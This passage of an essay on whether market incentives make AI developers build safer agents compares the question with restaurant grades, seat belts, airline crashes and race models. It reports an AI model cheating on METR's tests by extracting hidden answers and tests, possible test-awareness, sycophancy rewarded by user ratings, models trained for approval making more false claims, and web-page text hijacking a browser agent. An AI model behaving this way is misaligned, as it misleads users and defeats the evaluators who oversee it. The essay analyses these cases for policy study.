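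The evidence that the cards reduced hospital admissions has not held up well, though officials in many other places cited it when they proposed their own grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced, and that illness then fell across the region. Using the original method, they found almost the same "effect" in southern counties that had not changed their grading.

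In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result for Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, but agreed that the decline was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation and has direct evidence behind it.

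Without this finding, the one about inspection scores is also weaker. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors grade more generously, and Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out generous grading. Ho's research in other cities makes generous grading a serious possibility. According to the Transparency Policy Project, he found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

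Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the finding about revenue, and later work supports the idea that buyers will use a simple grade when they get one. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. It is much harder to tell whether the grades made restaurants safer. In a working-paper version of their study, Ho and colleagues explained that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions, so even well-designed studies may miss a large effect. If researchers with decades of hospital records cannot tell whether restaurants became safer, ordinary buyers have little hope of judging a product whose worst failures are equally rare.

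Los Angeles also offers some support for leaving disclosure to sellers. In cities that had not yet adopted the rule, restaurants could choose whether to display their grade cards, and their scores rose nearly as much. Economic theory predicts this when sellers can prove their quality for free. The best seller reveals its grade to avoid being taken for average, then the next best does the same, until buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Jin and Leslie cautioned that restaurants may simply have expected display to become compulsory. Sellers also do not always follow the theory. In another voluntary scheme, according to *Incomplete Disclosure*, some of the best restaurants did not display their A grades, apparently because they thought they did not need to show off.

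### Software security

Software is a closer comparison to AI agents than restaurants are. A program with a security hole runs like one without it until an attacker finds the hole. Sellers may not know about the hole either, as with the long-undetected flaws that Claude Mythos found.

Companies that sell AI agents have adopted some of the software industry's answers to this problem. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 18 of them, the company has a programme for reporting flaws, such as a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. For most of the 30, the company also refers to a recognised security or compliance standard. These measures help, but they don't always tell a buyer much. For example, HubSpot, which sells agents to businesses, had outsiders try to break into its agent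 product, but did not publish their methods or results.

Independent researchers have also found flaws without being invited to look for them. In 2025 they showed that malicious text on a web page could take control of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, because Comet could mistake the text for a command. A customer who reads the technology press could learn about this flaw before being harmed by it. But outsiders can find flaws this way only once they can use the product, which is too late to prevent harm done before release.

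### Agents that cheat on tests or recognise them

Testers can find rare failures by running an agent far more often than any user could, but only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it will in use.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software tasks. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to grade its work.

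The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

This was a test of capability, and METR still concluded, partly from other results that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. But METR had to look for cheating to find it. A customer who asks for a program that passes certain tests, and gets one, can't tell from the test results alone whether the agent cheated.

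METR also warned that good behaviour may become harder to interpret. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. A model that behaves better because it knows it is being tested could make a test badly misleading, though what METR saw does not prove that GPT-5.6 Sol did this.

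Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves safely in those. Testers will see one dangerous act in 10,000 tests and conclude that the agent is ten times safer than it is. Running more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in this wrong estimate.

### What developers disclose

Developers know more about their agents than anyone else. If buyers treated a developer's silence about safety as a bad sign, the companies with the safest agents would publish their safety results, and the rest would have to do the same.

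At the end of 2025, much of the safety information about AI agents was still not public. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. Companies had disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model it runs on. Companies reported capability test scores for nine agents, often without a matching safety evaluation.

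The researchers recorded only what was public or what companies told them, so some of these gaps may be tests that companies ran but did not disclose. Many of the 30 agents are built on another company's model. A buyer could read what OpenAI or Anthropic has published about the underlying model, but that leaves out the tools, memory and permissions that turn it into an agent. The larger AI companies disclosed the most. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while agents from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and from Manus had information in one.

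Companies disclose less about the models themselves than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the addition of new companies and from stricter criteria for several questions (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. Meta's score roughly halved. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

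Many of the questions concern training data and computing power, so a low score does not mean that a model is dangerous. The scores still offer evidence about incentives. The three most transparent companies, led by IBM with 95, all sell mainly to businesses, which supports the idea that professional buyers ask harder questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. On many topics, they do not expect market forces to improve transparency.

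### Who would pay an outside evaluator

Outside evaluators could partly solve this problem. An organisation that runs thousands of copies of an agent at once can test it on the 300,000 tasks that would take a user 150 years. Evaluators can also look for cheating and publish results that buyers understand, like crash-test ratings for cars. Zuckerberg called outside testing best practice, but Staufer and colleagues could document it for only three of the 30 agents they studied.

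Buyers would have trouble funding safety evaluations themselves. Suppose an evaluation costs $5 million and would save each of a million users $10 by helping them choose a safer agent. The total benefit is twice the cost, but once the result is public, anyone can use it without paying, so most people will wait for somebody else to pay. A large bank might find an evaluation worth $5 million for its own use, but it would have no particular reason to publish the result.

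Developers can easily afford evaluations, and those with safe agents should want to prove that they are safe. But a developer can choose its evaluator, and one that gives harsh verdicts may lose the next contract. Evaluators also have reputations to protect, but Klein and Leffler's condition applies to them as much as to developers. If an agent's failures are rare or concealed, customers will seldom discover that an evaluator was wrong to approve it.

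Evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information and said it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is meant to give outsiders better access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed it but reported that developers were already granting less than the employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

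Evaluators with better access would still need to decide what to measure. Leslie warned in an interview with Stanford GSB (2005) that health insurers given grades like those in restaurant windows might work towards the grading criteria even where the criteria were poor. AI developers could do the same by training their models on tasks like those in the test. Evaluators would have to keep changing their tests and keep some of them secret from the companies they assess.

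Los Angeles dealt with the problem of payment and access by using county inspectors, who visited at random, whether or not the owners agreed, and graded every restaurant on the same scale. Diners then spent more at restaurants with better grades, but this market reward relied on inspections that the county provided.

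## Whether buyers choose safety when they can see it

After the grade cards went up in Los Angeles, diners spent more at restaurants with an A. The market argument's third premise is that buyers of AI agents will likewise choose the safer agent when they can tell which one it is. To restrain developers, buyers must do this even when the safer agent costs more or does less, because a cheaper and more capable agent would sell well even to people who never thought about safety.

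Buyers are sometimes right to turn down a precaution, as with the $120 chainsaw guard. A refusal weakens the premise only when the precaution is worth more to the buyer than it costs.

### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, many Americans in the early 1950s wrongly expected to survive a car crash by being thrown clear of the car. They also feared that a seat belt would trap them if the car sank or caught fire. Researchers at Cornell University studied crash reports and found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of a significant injury.

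Ford gave all its 1956 cars stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel, and offered seat belts as a $9 option, according to *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, a museum note from The Henry Ford. Ford advertised these features heavily, then abandoned the campaign.

People still disagree about whether Ford's 1956 safety campaign failed. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* notes that the campaign did not increase car sales, and that many in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell." Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* quotes Henry Ford II, the head of the company, as complaining that Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." WordDisk's *Lifeguard (automobile safety)* marks the remark as needing a source, so Henry Ford II may never have said it.

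Ronan argues that safety did sell. One in seven buyers of new Fords ordered seat belts, far more than the company had expected. Curbside Classic puts the share at 20% and says it would have been higher without a shortage of belts. The campaign did not drive customers away either. According to Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, Ford neither gained nor lost sales against Chevrolet.

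These claims are compatible, because belts sold well for a new $9 option but did not win Ford customers from its main rival. The market argument needs safety to win customers from rivals, since Zuckerberg predicts that a developer which neglects alignment will fall behind. Ford's sales are a poor test of that prediction, though. Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* points out that Chevrolet also offered belts and a padded dashboard in 1956, with little promotion. A buyer who wanted them therefore did not have to switch to Ford.

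The campaign is also a poor test of what informed buyers want, since so many people believed that belts were dangerous. Ronan thinks Ford could have afforded to correct these beliefs, and that it set car safety back almost a decade by giving up. But a carmaker that teaches the public to want seat belts also creates customers for every other carmaker that sells them. General Motors, which owned Chevrolet, spent those years disputing the value of belts. An AI developer that pays to explain a danger to the public would face the same problem, because its rivals could sell the remedy too.

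### Seat belts and air bags

Buying a seat belt protects people only if they wear it. *The Greatest Show of Love* (University of Illinois Archives, 2022) reports that Ford and another carmaker, Nash, found that customers were removing belts from their cars in large numbers. *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) reports that a quarter of a century after Ford's campaign, fewer than 20% of people in cars wore belts, even though several studies had shown that they were highly effective.

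The economists Thaler and Rosen explained why people might not wear a lap belt. They estimated that wearing one was worth about $10 a year to the wearer, and argued that the time spent fastening and unfastening it could easily be worth more. For someone who makes 1,000 trips a year, $10 comes to a cent a trip. They valued a life at only $200,000, so the true benefit was probably larger. But people seem to weigh a small, certain nuisance against a tiny risk every time they get into a car, and they often choose to avoid the nuisance.

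Seat belt use in the United States rose from 11% in 1980 to between 58% and 68% by the mid-1990s, according to federal estimates. By the end of 1995, every state except New Hampshire had some kind of seat belt law. Opinions about belts may also have changed, so the laws may not explain the whole rise. Still, belt use had been voluntary for decades before the laws, and most people did not wear the belts already in their cars.

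The market did better with air bags, which require no effort from the driver after the purchase, though not at first. General Motors built only about 10,000 cars with air bags between the 1974 and 1976 model years, then stopped and blamed weak demand. Its officials later conceded that the company had not promoted them well. By 1992, more than half of new cars had at least one air bag. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, concluded that the market generally worked efficiently and that carmakers offered air bags because customers would pay for them. Customers became more willing to pay as they heard from friends and the media what had happened to people whose cars had air bags.

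Of all the evidence from cars, this finding favours Zuckerberg the most. Buyers learned about a safety feature and paid extra for it, and companies responded. But carmakers also faced regulation. The federal rule that Arnould and Grabowski wrote about was meant to make them fit either automatic belts or air bags from 1982, and regulations in the 1990s required air bags. A company that expects to be required to install a feature soon has less to lose by offering it early.

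Air bags also get unusually good publicity when they work. In March 1990, two Chryslers collided head-on over the top of a hill in Virginia at a combined speed of 70 miles per hour, in the first recorded crash in which air bags protected both drivers. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* reports that both walked away with minor injuries, although one had not been wearing a belt. People repeat stories like that, but an agent that doesn't leak a file gives its user no such story, so word of mouth will do less for a developer that prevents leaks.

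People who buy safety equipment may use it to take more risks. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire air bags and antilock brakes, but that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers suggest that drivers used the extra protection to travel faster. Others credit air bags with helping to reduce road deaths, so this result does not settle whether the devices work. Still, buyers can prefer a safer product and end up no safer, and faster driving could also endanger people outside the car.

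### Airlines after a crash

Few product failures get more publicity than a plane crash. Passengers have reason to care and can often fly with another airline, so an airline might expect to lose many customers after an accident. Insurance covers most of the direct costs, but the airline cannot insure itself against losing customers.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand for an airline's flights after an accident with the demand expected without one. Before the US government deregulated the industry in 1978, accidents had little or no effect on demand. They found weak signs that demand fell after later crashes. The drop was temporary and came to about 15% of one month's revenue, or around $40 million for an average-sized jet airline.

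Shareholders also lost money, but little compared with the accident's total cost to society. The airline's stock market value fell by an average of about $4.5 million, a statistically significant loss. If a crash killed 50 people and each life were valued at only $1 million, the deaths alone would cost society about 11 times what shareholders lost on average.

Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, describe larger movements in share prices after accidents. But they conclude that these movements reflect the use of airline shares as short-term investments, and so do not directly motivate airlines to become safer.

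Passengers who kept flying may still have cared about safety. A single crash is weak evidence that one airline is more dangerous than another, just as a year without mistakes is weak evidence that an AI agent is safe. Passengers may also have trusted the government to ground any unsafe airline. Both explanations make their behaviour more reasonable, but the airline loses the same small amount in either case, so its incentive to improve safety is no stronger.

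Airlines rarely compete by advertising better safety than their rivals. The economist Ian Savage considers safety arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation, but writes that it "rarely figures into overt inter-firm rivalry". In AI, by contrast, Anthropic has openly tried to make safety something companies compete on.

### Why users like flattery

Users reward AI developers whenever they pay for a model, return to it or rate its answers highly. If users reward answers that are bad for them, developers have a reason to produce more of those answers.

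Researchers have studied this most closely in the case of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common this is by giving 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other forum members had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

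They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. Half got a model that took their side about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got one that did not.

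People who got the flattering answers were more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Among participants who wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who got flattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

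Yet people preferred the answers that had this effect. They rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they trusted the model more. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again, in the two experiments that reported this as a percentage. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't solve the problem.

Their experiments compare approval with disapproval, because participants tended to read attempts at a neutral answer as mild approval. So some people may have disliked being criticised more than they liked being flattered. After a short exchange, participants only said what they would do, and nobody had to pay for a model or choose between two. Some people might tire of constant praise after a month. All the participants lived in the United States.

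People also probably did not know that they were choosing flattery, since they often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who mistakes flattery for the honest advice they wanted may still care about honesty. The experiments are therefore better evidence against the second premise, that users can recognise a bad agent, than against the third. They also undermine Zuckerberg's inference that an agent must be aligned with its users' interests if billions of them adopt it.

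### OpenAI's flattering update

For a few days in April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, provided a larger test of how users respond to flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its earlier answers. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

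OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to go by the users' response.

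OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. When one of them jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

This episode supports Zuckerberg in one way. Customers noticed a fault and complained in public, and within three days OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of users, had changed its product without an order from a regulator or court. OpenAI also said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release and treat such faults as a reason not to launch.

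But market incentives had also led OpenAI to release the update. It had evidence that users would come back more often, and it gave this more weight than its testers' doubts. In response to the complaints, OpenAI removed only the most obvious flattery. Altman said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the version OpenAI restored was one of these. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

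Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases suggest that the remaining flattery was not harmless just because fewer people complained about it. They do not prove that flattery caused the crises, since some of the people may have become ill anyway.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and was better at challenging delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message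 linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

This is closer to a real choice between safety and another quality, and many users seem to have preferred the other quality. They may have wanted only a friendlier manner, however, which a developer can provide without flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like, and this made no significant difference to how strongly people believed they were in the right. Their belief depended instead on whether the answer took their side. So a developer could sell a warm model that still tells people when they are wrong, although it would have to give up the higher ratings it could get by agreeing with them.

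### Models trained to win customers

OpenAI's update combined many changes, so we cannot tell from it how much of the flattery came from training on users' approval. El and Zou (2025) tested such training on its own in *Moloch's Bargain*, using simulated customers, voters and social media users.

For the sales task, El and Zou gave a small language model the description of an electronic product and had it write two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but each with a different biography, read both pitches, commented on them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the small model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, the small model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

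In the other two tasks, which worked the same way, the model wrote campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles. El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 products, candidates or articles, and tested them on another 1,024. They instructed the models to be truthful. They then used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to compare each message with its source and look for false or harmful content.

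The table shows some results from the second version of the training. Before training, each model would by definition win half its contests against itself.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
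| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. The exception is in the last row, where Llama became more popular and more accurate. Some of the increases were small. The 14% rise in misrepresentation that El and Zou report for Llama's sales pitches is only about three extra pitches out of 1,024. But Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled, from about 17 to 49.

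The results depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple demographic details, such as age, education and income, sales misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

El and Zou also checked whether real people responded like the simulated ones. Participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. So the training made the model more persuasive to humans. Most of its descriptions contained no false claims, however, so the result doesn't show that participants liked the false ones. Participants also couldn't check the claims that were false. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though its source did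 not say what the case was made of. A real customer who received a plastic one could return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish made-up claims in ways their simulated audience could not.

As with the pricing agents, shoppers have no say in which agent the seller uses. If a business picks its agent by comparing sales figures, it will favour the more persuasive one and may never learn that some of the extra sales came from false claims. Returns, bad reviews and consumer protection law can make the business care about false claims, but usually only after the agent has misled somebody.

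### Letting agents act without approval

How closely people supervise their coding agents is some evidence of how much they value safety. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it act by itself.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic research reposted by The Greek Courier, found that experienced users were much more likely to turn off approval requests. Automatic approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with 750 or more, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. The agents' longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

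These users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, so it would be unfair to conclude that they stopped caring. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* explains that they tended to step in when something looked unusual. A programmer who watches for trouble may supervise an agent better than one who approves every step without reading it. Anthropic also pointed out that some people may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start but only changed the setting later.

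Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users who kept the requests on approved 97% of them. Most were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate makes sense. But someone who has approved many harmless requests may not read the next one carefully, and Anthropic acknowledged that reviewing them can become a habit.

Approving each action is like fastening a seat belt. It takes a few seconds and almost never turns out to have mattered, so even people who want to be safe stop doing it properly. Anthropic responded by making auto mode, in which Claude works for longer without asking, the default on several of its paid plans. The company said auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If so, the change resembles the move from seat belts to air bags, because safety then depends less on what the user remembers to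 do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and was also selling the convenience. Auto mode's popularity can't confirm the company's results, because users who like the convenience would probably welcome it even if it were somewhat less safe.

### Businesses, consumers and revenue after an incident

Businesses should be better than consumers at choosing safe agents. A company gains nothing from a coding agent that flatters its programmers, and loses money if their code fails. It can test two agents on the same work before buying one, and its security staff can forbid employees from switching off safeguards they find tedious.

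Business buyers also measure output, which can lead them to accept more risk. Anthropic told customers that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of changes to a program. It named Adobe and three other companies whose teams already used the mode by default. These companies may well have concluded that it was safe. But a manager can see a 25% rise in output within weeks, while a small rise in the risk of a serious accident might not show up for years.

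Developers' sales after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face cannot show how customers reacted to it, because too much else affects sales. Suppose a developer's revenue would have grown by 10% in a month, but 3% of that revenue is lost because customers are worried about safety. Revenue still grows by about 7%, so the company appears unharmed. If it had released a better model that month, revenue might have grown by 15% despite the same loss. A fall in revenue would be just as hard to interpret, since a rival's new model or a price cut could cause it.

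Customers may also stay with a developer for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it. A business with a year-long contract cannot leave as soon as it reads about an incident. An OpenAI customer who considered moving to Anthropic would have learned that Anthropic had had similar, though less severe, incidents. Customers cannot reward a safer developer if every leading developer has the same problem.

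Borenstein and Zimmerman could separate the effect of a crash from other influences because there had been many airline accidents and demand for flights was fairly predictable. AI developers have had few serious incidents, and their sales are changing too fast to estimate with confidence what they would have been without one.

A researcher could get a clearer answer by offering people the same agent with and without a safeguard, telling them how much harm the safeguard prevents, and varying its price to see how many would pay $1, $5 or $20 a month. Businesses and consumers could take part separately. The researcher could also tell some buyers that the safeguard protects them and others that it protects strangers, to compare what people would pay for their own safety and for other people's.

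## How a race between developers changes the reward for care

Even when buyers will pay for a safer agent, a developer may earn more by being first with a more capable one. The market argument's fourth premise is that the reward for care exceeds the reward for speed. Both rewards depend on what rivals do. A developer that tests for an extra month loses little if its rivals do the same, but it can lose the lead if one of them doesn't.

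### Two developers, each careful or fast

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are fast, each earns 2, because neither gains a lead and both have more accidents. If only one is fast, the fast one earns 4 and the careful one earns nothing.

If customers reward care, some will switch to the careful developer when the other is fast, which moves an amount *r* from the fast developer to the careful one. When both developers make the same choice, customers have no reason to switch. The table shows what a developer earns in each case.

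| | Its rival is careful | Its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 3 | *r* |
| It is fast | 4 − *r* | 2 |

If *r* is below 1, a developer earns more by being fast, whatever its rival does. With *r* at 0.5, a developer facing a careful rival earns 3.5 by being fast and 3 by being careful. Facing a fast rival, it earns 2 by being fast and only 0.5 by being careful. Both developers therefore choose speed and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful won't help unless somebody enforces it, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

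If *r* is between 1 and 2, each developer does best by copying the other. With *r* at 1.5, a developer facing a careful rival earns 3 from care and 2.5 from speed, while one facing a fast rival earns 1.5 from care and 2 from speed. If both are careful or both are fast, neither has a reason to switch alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each developer will choose care if assured that the other will too, so nobody has to enforce a promise.

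If *r* is above 2, care pays better whatever the rival does, and developers need neither enforcement nor assurance.

The dispute between Zuckerberg and his critics is partly about the size of *r*. His claim that each developer can go at a safe pace without waiting for the others is true in this example if *r* is above 2. Axios called the developers' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", which means *r* is below 1. The developer that expects to pause if others verifiably do the same sounds like a player in a stag hunt, though a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same and then not pause.

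They could all be right, each about a different kind of care. Customers soon notice an agent that ignores their instructions, so the reward for preventing that may be large. The reward for preventing harm to strangers, or harm that nobody can trace, is probably close to zero.

### What makes cooperation likelier

A developer in a stag hunt has to judge how likely its rival is to be careful. In this example, care is the better choice if the developer puts that probability above 2 − *r*, which is 80% if *r* is 1.2 but only 20% if *r* is 1.8. A larger reward from customers therefore helps even when it is too small to make care the better choice regardless of what the rival does, because developers need less trust in each other.

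More rivals make this harder. Suppose one fast rival can spoil the result for everyone. If a developer has five rivals and each is 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 59%, which isn't enough when *r* is 1.2.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote about the same problem while all three worked at OpenAI. They list five things that make cooperation likelier:

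- more trust that others will cooperate
- a larger gain when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain for one that cheats
- a worse result when nobody cooperates.

When customers reward care, a developer loses less by being the only careful one and gains less by being the only fast one. Liability and regulation can have the same effects. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. In established industries, courts and regulators, as well as customers, have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

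They expect cooperation to be harder when the leading developers are close together, since a small gain in speed can then change who is ahead. It is also harder when losing is much worse than winning. They mention that OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A rival that believed this and took the lead would have less to fear from OpenAI, and so less reason to cut corners to stay ahead.

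Cooperation is easier if developers face the same choice many times. Suppose *r* is zero and both developers have been careful so far. If one switches to speed, it gains 1 in that round. If its rival then chooses speed in every later round, the developer that switched first loses 1 in each of those rounds. A developer that expects many more rounds would therefore stay careful, even without any reward from customers.

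The threat of retaliation works only if the rival notices the switch and has later rounds in which to respond. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single choice. If self-improving AI gave the winner a lead that nobody could close, the threat of future retaliation would be a weak deterrent.

They also admit that speed may be worth less than developers think. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business researchers believe this often outweighs the advantage of being first. In the example, that would reduce the 4 that a lone fast developer earns. If it fell below 3, a developer with a careful rival would stay careful even if customers didn't care about safety.

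### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

The payoffs in the two-developer example are assumed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety competing teams would choose in a race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

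A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company might have an *e* near 1 without hating its rivals if losing would bankrupt it.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e*, but only if the AI works, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

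*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

When µ is 1 and two teams are fully hostile, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the chance of disaster for other cases where µ is 1.

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
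| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Greater hostility between teams raises the danger because it makes losing worse. Adding teams also raises it, because each team wins less often and so suffers the consequences of its own cuts to safety less often, while a cut still improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

More surprisingly, information about rivals also raises the danger. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can see how close the runner-up is. If two fully hostile teams are 0.2 apart in capability, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2, because with any more it could lose to a rival that took no precautions. On average two such teams are a third apart, so the winner's average safety level is one third and the chance of disaster is 67%. Teams that don't know where they stand cut safety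 less, since most cuts would not change who wins.

When skill matters more, developers have less to gain from being careless, because they can win by being better. If µ is 2, so that differences in capability matter twice as much as before, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities will take every precaution.

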